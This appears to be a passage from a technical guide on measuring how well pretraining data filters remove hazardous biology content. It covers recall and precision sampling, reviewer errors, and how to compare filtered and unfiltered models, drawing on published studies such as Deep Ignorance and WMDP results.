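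When a developer fixes the share in advance, changes in the data show up in the threshold instead. Suppose the developer always removes the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, using the same classifier, and the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.2. The new data then contains less text that the classifier scores as hazardous, and someone should check whether those scores are correct. A share that stays the same without being fixed is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a fall in one source or language can cancel out a rise in another.

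## How can a developer estimate what the filter missed and what it removed by mistake?

A filter can miss a hazardous document or remove a harmless one. The share of data it removes doesn't show how often it makes either mistake. People have to read documents and apply the hazard criteria to find out, and since nobody can read a whole training set, a developer has to estimate the errors from samples. Sampling works well for harmless documents that the filter removed, but badly for hazardous ones that it missed.

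Suppose a developer collects 1 billion documents, and the fraction that is hazardous, called the prevalence, is 0.1%. Suppose also that the filter removes 95% of the hazardous documents and 4% of the harmless ones.

| | Removed | Retained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 39,960,000 | 959,040,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Total | 40,910,000 | 959,090,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

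Researchers usually describe such a filter with four measures:

- Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removed: 950,000 / 1,000,000 = 95%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it removed: 39,960,000 / 999,000,000 = 4%.
- Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous: 950,000 / 40,910,000 ≈ 2.3%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is about 0.045. It reaches 1 only if the filter makes no mistakes.

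Precision is so low because there are 999 harmless documents for every hazardous one, so the 4% of harmless documents that the filter removes far outnumber the 95% of hazardous ones. About 42 of every 43 documents it removes are harmless. The filter may still be a good one, because it cuts the hazardous share from one document in 1,000 to about one in 19,000 while removing 4.1% of the developer's data.

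### Checking published figures against each other

The removed documents are either hazardous or harmless, so

removal share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate.

In the example, this is 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.04 ≈ 4.1%.

The removal share is therefore a weighted average of recall and the false-positive rate, so it must lie between them. Suppose a developer reported a recall of 95%, a false-positive rate of 4% and a removal share of 1%. An outsider could tell, without seeing any documents, that these figures can't all be true of the same data, whatever the prevalence. The most likely explanation would be that the developer measured the error rates on a prepared test set and the removal share on its training data.

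An outsider who knows three of these quantities can also work out the fourth. For prevalence,

prevalence = (removal share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

This needs precise figures. If the example's 4% false-positive rate were 3.9% rounded up, the true prevalence would be about 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

Precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, gives a more reliable check. Even for a filter that catches everything hazardous, precision can't exceed the prevalence of hazardous documents in the original collection divided by the share of documents removed. Suppose a developer removed 4.1% of its documents and claimed that most of the removed documents were hazardous. For that to be true, over 2% of the original collection must have been hazardous, which would be surprising for general web text.

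O'Brien and colleagues published enough about their keyword check to try estimating what it missed and what it removed by mistake. They tested the check on documents they had held back when building the filter. One test set contained papers that the WMDP team had sorted and rewritten versions of those papers. A larger set added web documents labelled by a language model.

| Test set | Recall | Precision | F1 |
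|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted papers and rewrites | 98.02% | 58.28% | 0.73 |
| The same, plus web documents | 98.21% | 44.02% | 0.61 |

They take this as a sign that the keyword check probably catches the vast majority of the documents they wanted to remove. That seems fair for scientific papers. But the added web documents were all ones the keyword check had already flagged, so it couldn't have missed any of them. The larger set includes 1,027 such documents labelled as hazardous, and counting them as caught raises recall from 98.02% to 98.21%. All the evidence about misses therefore comes from the papers and their rewrites. The keyword list came from other papers in the same collection, so the test shows little about whether the check would catch a forum thread that describes the same technique in slang.

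The published results don't include false-positive rates, but readers can calculate them from the sizes of the test sets. The keyword check wrongly flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in the smaller set and 69% in the larger one. In pretraining, it removed only 8.42% of all documents. The share removed lies between recall and the false-positive rate, so if the keyword check did better than chance, its false-positive rate on the pretraining data was at most 8.42%.

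These figures are compatible because the harmless test documents were mostly biology papers or web pages full of virology terms, the kind of text on which a keyword check makes most of its mistakes. But a developer who published only the 98% recall and the 8.42% removal share would leave readers to assume that both described the same data.

The test also covers only the keyword check, not the classifier that made the final decision in some versions of the filter. Those versions remove a document only if both steps flag it, so a hazardous document that either step misses stays in the data. If the classifier caught 90% of the hazardous documents that reached it (an invented figure), the whole filter's recall would be 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 88%.

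### Reading what the filter removed

A developer can measure mistaken removals with fairly little effort, because they make up a large part of what the filter removed. In the invented example, experts who read 10,000 randomly chosen removed documents would find about 232 hazardous ones. Precision would be 2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0% to 2.6%. (The method that produces such an interval captures the true value 95% of the time.) This interval implies that the filter removed between about 830,000 and 1.07 million hazardous documents. The other removed documents were harmless, so the false-positive rate is very close to 4%.

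A filter can have a low overall false-positive rate and still remove much of the harmless material in one subject. Suppose the collection includes 5 million harmless biology documents and the filter removes 3 million of them. The model loses 60% of those documents, while the overall false-positive rate is still 4%. The developer should therefore report the rate separately for the subjects closest to the hazard, as well as for the whole collection, because a biologist deciding whether to use the model would care much more about the rate for biology.

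### Sampling what the filter kept

To measure recall directly, a developer could draw a random sample before filtering, have experts label it, and check which of the hazardous documents the filter removes. Finding enough hazardous documents this way would be difficult.

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the dispute and often uses software to find them among hundreds of thousands of emails, so the other side wants to know what the software missed. According to e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), measuring recall (the share of relevant documents the software found) to within about 5 percentage points takes about 400 relevant documents. If 0.1% of a developer's documents were hazardous, experts would have to read about 400,000 documents to find 400 hazardous ones.

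Smaller tests can be almost worthless. In an example on the legal site JD Supra, recall is 75% with a confidence interval of 35% to 97%, which is the interval one gets when software finds 6 of only 8 relevant documents. If a developer reported only "75% recall" from a test that small, readers wouldn't know that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

Lawyers often use an elusion test instead. The law firm Sidley describes it as reviewing a random sample of the "null set", which consists of the documents that the search terms didn't match and those that reviewers rejected. In a dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, the null set had 590,706 documents, according to the decision published by FindLaw. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant. At that rate, the null set would contain about 490 relevant documents, with an interval of roughly 60 to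 1,780.

For a hazard filter, the null set is the retained set. Suppose experts read 3,000 randomly chosen retained documents and find nothing hazardous. If a fraction *p* of the retained set is hazardous, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the experts can be 95% confident that the hazardous share is below 0.1%. When a sample contains no hazardous documents, dividing 3 by the number of documents read gives approximately this upper limit.

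But 0.1% of 959,090,000 is about 959,000 documents. The filter removed 950,000 hazardous documents, so the clean sample allows recall to be as low as

950,000 / (950,000 + 959,000) ≈ 50%.

The developer could truthfully report that experts read 3,000 documents and found none that were hazardous. If 0.1% of the collection were hazardous, experts would get the same result one time in 20 without any filtering.

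The same test is more informative in law because relevant documents are less rare there. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. Recall could then be anywhere from 83% to 99%, a wide but useful range. That search leaves about 25 documents behind for every relevant one it finds, while the invented filter leaves about 1,000 behind for every hazardous one it removes. With so many documents left behind, a tiny uncertainty about the share that are hazardous becomes a large number of missed documents.

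The obvious response is to read more.

| Retained documents read, none hazardous | Upper bound on hazardous share | Missed documents allowed | Lowest recall | Chance of a clean sample if recall is really 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 959,000 | 50% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 96,000 | 91% | 21% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 48,000 | 95% | 4% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 9,600 | 99% | Almost none |

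As the last column shows, a developer shouldn't plan on a clean sample. The filter leaves 50,000 hazardous documents, and a large enough sample will include some. If experts read 100,000 retained documents and found 5 hazardous ones, they would estimate that the filter missed about 48,000, with an interval of 16,000 to 112,000. If the number of hazardous documents removed is known to be 950,000, recall would be between 89% and 98%. This is a much better result than the clean sample of 3,000, even though reporting 5 hazardous documents sounds worse than reporting none. Reading the sample would take over 3,300 hours of expert time at two minutes per document.

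### Finding the misses with less reading

A developer can reduce the work by using the classifier's scores to decide which parts of the retained set to sample more heavily. Suppose about 9 million retained documents scored just below the threshold and 950 million scored far below it. Suppose also that 40,000 of the 50,000 missed documents are among the 9 million. Experts who read 5,000 documents from this smaller group would find about 22 hazardous ones. They could then estimate that the filter had missed between 25,000 and 61,000 documents in that group.

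A small amount of reading would show the developer that the filter isn't perfect and provide examples of what it misses. But if experts read 30,000 of the other 950 million documents and found nothing hazardous, those 950 million could still include 95,000 hazardous ones. Sampling by score therefore gives a good minimum for the number of misses but a poor maximum. It is weakest at finding the filter's worst failures, which are hazardous documents that scored close to zero. In the two-step filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, over nine in ten documents never reached the classifier, so they have no score.

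A more capable model could help search that large remainder. Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run on their entire pretraining data, but a developer could afford to run such a model on a random million of the 959 million retained documents. In the invented example, about 52 of these would be hazardous. If the model flagged 10,000 documents, including nearly all 52, experts would read those 10,000 instead of a million. They would still need to sample the documents the model passed, because it might miss the same hazardous documents as the filter.

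The developer could also insert documents already known to be hazardous, run the filter and count how many survive. If it inserted 2,000 and the filter removed 1,900, recall on these documents would be 95%, with an interval of about 94% to 96%. The developer would have to remove the surviving documents before training, or the test would add hazardous data to the training set.

This estimate applies only to hazardous text like the inserted documents. Suppose half of them were scientific papers and half were forum posts, and the filter caught 98% of the papers but only 60% of the posts. Recall on the inserted documents would be 79%. If papers made up only a tenth of the hazardous documents in the real data and forum posts made up the rest, recall there would be about 64%. The developer should publish a figure for each type of document and language, since readers can't recover these from the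 average.

Inserted documents also have to be new to the filter. A developer who inserted the examples used to train its classifier would mostly be testing whether the classifier recognizes documents it has already seen. The test would be more convincing if outside experts chose the documents and kept them secret until the filter had run. This is one of the few ways an outsider could measure recall without access to the training data.

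### When the readers make mistakes

All these estimates assume that the people reading the samples are right. Douglas Forrest, who works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs in large lawsuits, shows how much this can matter in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. In his invented lawsuit, reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software sets another 4 million aside unread. An elusion sample suggests that 80,000 relevant documents are among the unread ones. Recall then appears to be

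250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000) ≈ 76%.

Someone then checks samples of the documents that the reviewers marked. Only 90% of those marked as relevant are relevant, which leaves 225,000. Among those marked as irrelevant, 40% turn out to be relevant, which adds 300,000 misses. Recall is therefore 225,000 / 605,000 ≈ 37%.

Forrest chose these numbers to make his point, and his clients usually want stricter tests, but he also cites real cases. Maura Grossman and colleagues found that elusion tests gave a recall of 94% where sampling every group gave 65%, and 91% where it gave 55%. In a comparison by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion sample implied 100% recall, while an expert's blind review of a sample from the whole collection gave 64%. In litigation over insulin prices, a judge refused to let a defendant rely on an elusion sample alone.

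A two-step filter similarly divides documents into those that fail both steps, those that match the keywords but pass the classifier, and those that never match the keywords. A developer should sample all three groups. The second deserves particular attention because its documents are about the relevant subject and only the classifier kept them in the data.

Forrest also warns that reviewers may be biased if they know that every document in front of them has already been rejected as irrelevant. Someone who reads only retained documents might likewise expect them to be harmless. A developer could avoid this by mixing removed and retained documents without telling the readers which is which. One American court's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) required the same sampling test whether the review was software-assisted or done entirely by people.

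When hazardous documents are very rare, readers' false alarms distort the estimate more than their misses do. Suppose an expert reads 100,000 retained documents, recognises all 5 hazardous ones and also wrongly marks one harmless document in every 1,000. The expert will report about 105 hazardous documents. A developer who accepts that count will estimate that the filter missed about a million hazardous documents across the retained set and that its recall is below 50%. The true recall is about 95%.

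There is a standard correction for such errors:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (reader's recall − false-alarm rate).

With an observed rate of 0.105%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and perfect recall, the formula gives the correct answer of 0.005%. But if the developer had measured the expert's false-alarm rate as 0.09%, the formula would give 0.015%, three times the correct figure. A developer is unlikely to know an expert's false-alarm rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point. It is better to have a second expert check every document that the first one marks, here only 105 documents.

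The developer can estimate how many hazardous documents the readers overlooked by planting known hazardous documents in their pile, since rechecking only the documents they marked won't reveal this. If the readers recognise 80% of the planted documents and find 5 real ones, the pile probably contained about 6 real ones. The developer should publish both the corrected estimate and the raw counts so that others can redo the calculation under different assumptions.

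### High scores on test sets

A classifier's score on a prepared test may not predict how well it filters real data, so developers have good reason to read large samples of real data, even though this is expensive. When Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers on synthetic documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules scored best, with an F1 of 0.96, against 0.94 for a much smaller trained model. But adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse, and they ended up using the smaller model alone.

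Their suspicion that synthetic documents differ too much from real ones seems even more plausible because both the harmful and the harmless documents in the test were a model's answers to exam questions. The classifiers therefore only had to tell one kind of exam answer from another, without having to handle a scanned patent, a badly translated manual or a long page with one dangerous paragraph.

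How the two steps were combined may also have contributed. If Sonnet reviewed only documents that the smaller classifier had flagged, it could only put documents back into the training data, however well it scored on its own. That would explain why the filter got weaker, but not why the resulting model did slightly better than one trained without filtering. That improvement may be due to chance, since the uncertainty on the main accuracy figures was about 0.4 percentage points.

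F1 would be hard to interpret even if the test documents were perfectly realistic, because it depends on what share of them is hazardous. The invented filter has an F1 of 0.045 on the training data. On a test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, the same filter would catch 950 of the hazardous documents and wrongly flag 40 of the harmless ones, giving it a precision of 96% and an F1 of about 0.95. A developer could truthfully report 0.95 in a model card, and readers would probably think the filter was nearly always right.

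F1 also doesn't distinguish between missing hazardous documents and removing harmless ones. A filter that scores 0.96 could remove nothing by mistake but miss 8% of hazardous documents, or it could miss nothing while 8% of what it removes is harmless. A developer worried about weapons would rank these two filters differently from one worried about losing useful biology data.

Chen and colleagues read real documents that had been flagged. These documents are useful evidence about precision but not about misses, because missed documents weren't flagged.

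F1 isn't a reliable way to compare a document filter with a token filter, because the two scores measure success at different tasks. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medical text, report an F1 of 0.94 for their document classifier and 0.89 for their token classifier, both on web documents. Yet token filtering worked much better. They estimate that an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest document-filtered model, and less than a seven-thousandth to match their largest model trained with single tokens removed.

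### How much do small labelling errors matter?

Rathi and Radford tested whether a few wrong labels average out over a large dataset. They randomly flipped some of their best token classifier's decisions, so that some medical tokens were labeled non-medical and the reverse, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with the altered labels.

Their classifier agreed with the reference labels 89% of the time, so it started with an error rate of 11%. If its accuracy is *a* and each decision has a probability *r* of being flipped, the new error rate is

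1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*).

The last term counts the wrong decisions that a flip happens to correct. Flipping 5% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Rathi and Radford found that small increases like this made filtering much less effective. Once the error rate was high, further errors did less damage.

Repetition may be part of the reason. Suppose the same dangerous fact appears in 20 documents, and the filter independently misses 5% of hazardous documents (a recall of 95%). The chance that it removes all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the fact would more likely than not survive somewhere in the training data. A model may or may not learn the fact from one surviving copy.

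The result may not carry over directly to hazard filters. The reference labels themselves contained errors, so the classifier may have been right in some of the 11% of cases. The added errors were also random, while real filters tend to fail on a particular language or style of writing. A filter that misses all the Russian text may leave a complete set of instructions, yet it could have the same recall as one that misses only 5% of every topic, which is another reason to report recall by type of document.

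Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can give useful results if developers lower its threshold until it misses very little. The filter then removes a great deal of harmless text too, but a large enough model can learn harmless subjects from what remains. This supports the cautious thresholds that some developers choose, although the more aggressive filters made Rathi and Radford's models somewhat worse at everything.

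A larger classifier won't necessarily correct the mistakes in its training labels. In another experiment, small classifiers were trained and used to label new text, and a larger classifier was then trained on those labels. The larger classifier outperformed the small one on tokens but did consistently worse on whole documents.

Many hazard filters learn at least partly from labels that a model produced. O'Brien and colleagues used such labels in both their training and test sets. If the same model labels both sets, the test will count the filter as correct when it repeats that model's consistent mistakes. A developer should therefore have people label at least part of the test set, and report how often their labels differed from the model's.

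### What to publish

A useful disclosure for the invented filter could fit in one table. In this example, experts read 10,000 removed and 100,000 retained documents, and the developer inserted 2,000 documents known to be hazardous.

| Figure | Estimate | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal share | 4.09% | None needed | Count of all documents |
| Precision | 2.3% | 2.0% to 2.6% | 232 of 10,000 removed documents hazardous |
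| False-positive rate | 4.0% | 3.99% to 4.01% | Same sample |
| Hazardous documents missed | 48,000 | 16,000 to 112,000 | 5 of 100,000 retained documents hazardous |
| Recall | 95% | About 88% to 99% | Both samples |
| Prevalence before filtering | 0.1% | About 0.08% to 0.12% | Both samples |
| Recall on inserted documents | 95% | 94% to 96% | Filter removed 1,900 of 2,000 |

The intervals for recall and prevalence combine the extreme ends of the intervals from the two samples, so they are slightly wider than necessary. Recall on inserted documents needs its own row because its interval is much narrower, and a developer with both recall figures might be tempted to quote only the figure for inserted documents.

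The developer should publish the raw counts behind each estimate, much as reporting standards for medical tests require. It should say how it chose the samples, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew what the filter had decided and how it settled disagreements. If it sampled score bands at different rates, it should also give the size of each band so that readers can recalculate the total. It should report recall and the false-positive rate separately for the main languages, sources and subjects, even where the samples are small and the intervals wide.

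A developer that can't pay experts to read 100,000 documents can still publish what a smaller sample supports. If experts found no hazardous documents in a sample of 3,000, the hypothetical developer could write that its filter removed at least about half of the hazardous documents, with 95% confidence. That would be less impressive than a high F1 on synthetic text, but it would describe the model's actual training data.

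## What should tests of the model with and without filtering report?

Even a good estimate of what a filter missed doesn't show what the model learned, and a low score from a filtered model proves little on its own.

O'Brien and colleagues tested several models on hazardous biology questions for which guessing gives 25%. The model trained with their strong filter scored 24.44%. A model trained on all the hazardous documents got the same score, because the researchers then applied circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, post-training methods that disrupt how a model processes hazardous text. On a multiple-choice version of the test, this second model scored 27.42%, below the filtered model's 35.37%. A reader could not tell from these scores which model had trained without the hazardous documents.

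A model can also score badly because it is small, was trained only briefly, refuses to answer or is given a poorly written prompt. Rathi and Radford dropped medical exams for their smaller models because even the unfiltered ones scored too low for any effect of filtering to show.

Comparing paired models solves much of this problem. If two models are alike except that one was trained on filtered data, anything else that lowers the score should affect both. The difference between their scores is then due to filtering or chance.

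### What has to match

The two models need the same architecture, number of parameters and number of training tokens. Apart from the hazardous material, their training data also needs a similar mix of subjects, which depends partly on what the developer uses to replace the removed text. Both models must go through the same later training, and the testers must give them the same questions and prompts and score their answers the same way.

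Comparing models at different stages of training can easily produce a false result. EleutherAI's download page for the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, has a table that compares every model's scores with those of the finished unfiltered model, even for models that had only completed pretraining. One of these, trained with the strong filter, scored 33.29% on the multiple-choice biology questions, 9.68 points below the finished unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model had scored only 38.25% at the same stage, so the difference between matched models is 4.96 points. The rest comes from mid-training, which only the finished unfiltered model had received.

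The same mistake reverses the result on MMLU, a broad exam with 57 subjects. The filtered model scored 1.46 points below the finished unfiltered model, but 0.66 points above the unfiltered model at the same stage. Readers can work this out because EleutherAI's table includes both unfiltered models. If a developer published only the differences, readers couldn't correct them.

If only the filtered model has had refusal training, some of its wrong answers will be refusals. The developer should test both models before this training or give it to both.

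### Anthropic's 33%

In Chen and colleagues' paired models, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The "33% relative" reduction in their summary is this drop divided by the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance. The drop is also 8.6% of the unfiltered model's accuracy (2.9 / 33.7). All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one could get a very different impression of the filter's effect.

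Subtracting chance makes sense, because random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. But the relative figure becomes unstable as the unfiltered model's score approaches chance. If filtering lowered a score from 27% to 26%, the relative reduction would be 50%, though the model would get only one fewer question right in every hundred. A developer should therefore publish both raw scores and the chance level next to any relative figure.

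The relative figure is also less precise than it looks. Chen and colleagues don't say whether ±0.4 is a standard error or a 95% interval. If it is a standard error and the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. If it is a 95% interval, the range is about 28% to 39%. A standard error of 0.4 would ordinarily require about 14,000 questions, several times as many as WMDP contains, so the researchers may have averaged over several runs or prompts.

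They also describe the model as medium-sized without giving its parameter or token count. Without filtering, the model scored just 8.7 points above chance, so even perfect filtering couldn't have lowered its score by much more than that. The experiment is good evidence that the filter removed some knowledge from this model, but much weaker evidence about a larger model that would have learned more without filtering.

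### The *Deep Ignorance* scores

O'Brien and colleagues give a fuller account. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, counting both pretraining and mid-training. They stopped training when the unfiltered model scored 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments. The only difference between the weak and strong filters was that the weak one added the classifier in mid-training.

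| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice (868 questions) | 42.97% | 33.99% | 35.37% |
| WMDP-Bio, fill-in (1,076 questions) | 36.34% | 26.77% | 24.44% |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 44.92% | 44.82% | 43.21% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.44% | 76.88% | 75.73% |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 47.08% | 54.05% | 47.29% |
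| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.75% | 55.78% | 55.90% |

By Anthropic's measure, the weak filter removed 50% of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice questions and 84% on the fill-in questions. The strong filter removed 42% on the multiple-choice questions and 105% on the fill-in questions, where the model scored slightly below chance. So filtering brought the models close to guessing only on the fill-in test. They kept about half of their above-chance score on the multiple-choice test, though that score may not measure only knowledge.

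With 868 questions, each multiple-choice score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 9-point drop under the weak filter is therefore real, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 14 points. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably narrow that interval. The 1.4-point difference between the two filters could easily be chance, so it does not show that the weak filter works better.

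A developer should list each general test separately, because an average can hide where a change comes from. With the weak filter, the average over the four general tests rises from 56.05% to 57.88%, but nearly all of the rise comes from a 7-point gain on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. Removing text about dangerous viruses is unlikely to have caused that gain, and the strong filter had no such effect. LAMBADA scores seem to be sensitive to mid-training in general, since the unfiltered model's score fell from 63% to 47% during that stage.

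### Clues in the answers

A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without the knowledge they are meant to test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. The unfiltered model's score of 50% on the public version is therefore much weaker evidence of knowledge than it first appears.

They dealt with this in two ways. First, they showed three other language models the answer choices without the questions. All three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions, where random guessing would produce about 20. They dropped those 405, which left the 868 "robust" questions in the table.

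Their fill-in test also changes the format. Suppose the question is which organ makes insulin. In a multiple-choice test, the model is given "pancreas" alongside three other organs and can compare them. In the fill-in version, the testers give it one answer at a time and measure the probability it assigns to those words, adjusting for length. The answer with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's choice. The testers removed questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

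During mid-training, the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score rose by 4.7 points but its fill-in score rose by only 0.3, which suggests that the formats measure different things. The mid-training data included a lot of instructional text, so the model may have learned more about taking tests than about viruses. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that general tricks for multiple-choice questions explain why some of their attacks raised the filtered models' scores only in that format.

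The fill-in test can err in the opposite direction, by understating what a model knows. A model may know a fact but assign a low probability to the question writer's wording. A score at chance on this test therefore doesn't prove that the model knows nothing, and a developer should report results for both formats.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in probability that are too small to change the model's answer. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 5% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, its accuracy stays the same. Glarou and Jaggi avoided this problem by measuring how improbable the correct answer was under each model, which they call task loss. Task loss is harder to explain to the public than accuracy, but more useful for small models that score near chance.

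Free-form answers can show outsiders differences between filtering methods that exam scores miss. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered and token-filtered models both scored near chance on a medical entrance exam. Rathi and Radford then had another model grade their models' answers to health questions that consumers often search for. The token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering did less damage. One filtered model said that bone cysts were a type of bacteria.

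### Harmless knowledge and practical work

A filter can leave a model's average score on general tests almost unchanged while lowering its scores in the subjects closest to the hazard. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, so they used those subjects to choose between filters. O'Brien and colleagues reported high-school and college biology separately from the rest of MMLU. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups, because those subjects overlap with the knowledge they were trying to remove.

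In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, removing medical documents raised task loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general ones. The side effect on biology was about a third as large as the effect on medicine, and someone looking only at the general result would have missed it.

A small or noisy test can miss a serious loss, so "no significant drop" does not by itself show that nothing was lost. An equivalence test is better because it checks whether the data rule out any change larger than a stated margin. Maiwald and colleagues ran one on 3,000 non-viral proteins. Filtering changed their models' prediction error by at most 0.008 units, and they could rule out a change larger than 0.02. A developer that claims to have preserved its model's ability in ordinary biology should report an equivalence test and explain why it considers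 the margin harmless.

All the tests so far are short. Someone trying to misuse a model would more likely want help with a long task, such as planning an experiment, working out why it failed and deciding what to try next. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions don't measure a model's ability to help with such work. Their models had no instruction training and could hardly have attempted it. A commercial developer could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same instruction training, then have experts grade their work on harmless laboratory problems that require similar skills.

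Tests should cover more than one task, because filtering may affect some tasks more than others. In protein models with 150 million parameters, Maiwald and colleagues found that removing viral proteins from the training data made the models clearly worse at predicting which parts of a viral protein touch each other. They found no significant effect at that size on predicting the effects of mutations.

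### Chance, prompts and thresholds

Developers should report the number of questions and an interval for each score, including subtopic scores. Maiwald and colleagues' largest filtered model showed an apparently large loss of 0.29 on their mutation-ranking scale for the virus family that includes dengue. That estimate rests on three experiments, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.61 to a gain of 0.03.

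These intervals account for the choice of questions or experiments, but not for variation between training runs. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points will score slightly differently. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter because of the cost, and they list this as a limitation. A developer could train a pair of small models, one with filtering and one without, several times and check whether the effect of filtering is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

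A developer should also describe how testers tried to prompt correct answers from the models, and testers should put equal effort into both models. If they spend a week finding good prompts for the unfiltered model and then simply reuse them on the filtered one, the test may underestimate the filtered model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 16 example questions with answers, and separately used a search program to find a string of characters that made correct answers more likely. They ran each attack three times, and the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one, especially on the fill-in test.

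Results at several filter thresholds let readers weigh each gain in safety against what is lost to get it. EleutherAI reports that the model trained with the most lenient filter in *Deep Ignorance* scored 38.02% on the multiple-choice biology questions and 29.37% on the fill-in questions. Compared with the unfiltered model, it lost about 28% of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice questions and 61% on the fill-in questions. The strong filter, which removed nine times as many pretraining documents, lowered the fill-in score roughly to chance and the MMLU score by another point.

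Publishing the results for every threshold also makes it harder to present a chance result as a real effect. A developer that tries ten thresholds and reports only the one with the biggest drop is partly reporting noise. Chen and colleagues plotted results for several thresholds as well as the one they selected, and acknowledged that the effect on mathematics went up at some thresholds and down at others. A stricter method is to choose the threshold using one set of questions and report the result on another.

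### When nobody trains the unfiltered model

Training a second, unfiltered version of a frontier model would roughly double the cost of pretraining. It would also produce the kind of model the filter was meant to prevent, which the developer would have to guard or delete. It's therefore unreasonable to expect one for every release, but there are cheaper comparisons.

The most obvious option is to train two smaller models on samples of the same data, one with the same filter applied and one without. Comparing them can show that the filter removes knowledge at that size, but not that the full-size model lacks it, since a larger model may learn a fact from one document that survived the filter, while a small model would need to see the fact many times.

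Research on quality filters, which select well-written or educational text, shows that a filter's effect can change with model size. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), training on educational web pages instead of another web collection raised a 240-million-parameter model's score on a test of logical inference by 5.0 points, but lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score by 4.4 points. Science scores rose at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) also finds that the best quality filter depends on model size, and that sometimes no filter is best. These results may not carry over to hazard filters, which have a different purpose, but a developer should train pairs of models, with and without filtering, in at least two or three sizes before relying on the comparison.

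A developer can also start two models from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and continue training one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. This saves most of the computation, but it tests filtering only after the split. Both models start with any hazardous material the checkpoint has already learned. If earlier filtering kept that material out, the unfiltered model has only the last part of training to learn it.

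Both problems could make filtering look less effective than it was. Rathi and Radford report that most of the gains from filtering come early in training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also cites evidence that models may learn less from material added after pretraining than from material included in it. A late comparison may therefore reveal little. For example, the *Deep Ignorance* models trained with the weak and strong filters had the same pretraining filter and differed only in mid-training. The weak filter came out 1.4 points ahead on one biology test and 2.3 points behind on the other, so the comparison hardly separates them.

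Some newer methods get both versions from a single training run. *Beyond Data Filtering* directs what the model learns from hazardous text into a reserved set of parameters that can later be deleted. The model before deletion serves as the unfiltered version. The paper tests this only on models of 64 million and 254 million parameters, with Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles standing in for hazardous knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses removable modules in a similar way and reports that the results closely track those of real data filtering across model sizes, which Maiwald and colleagues give as 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

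This could become the best substitute, but only for developers who build their models this way. If a developer only filters its data, the result from a modular model is evidence about a different model. Even in a modular model, some hazardous knowledge could end up outside the reserved parameters, and then both versions would have it.

Comparing the filtered model with an existing unfiltered one is even cheaper, but usually less informative. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini couldn't isolate the effect of filtering because the models differed in too many other ways.

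### Does filtering work better on larger models?

The remaining option is to train pairs of models, with and without filtering, at several sizes and extrapolate to the released model. The extrapolation depends on how the effect of filtering changes with model size, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question. Several 2026 studies suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, though not on every measure.

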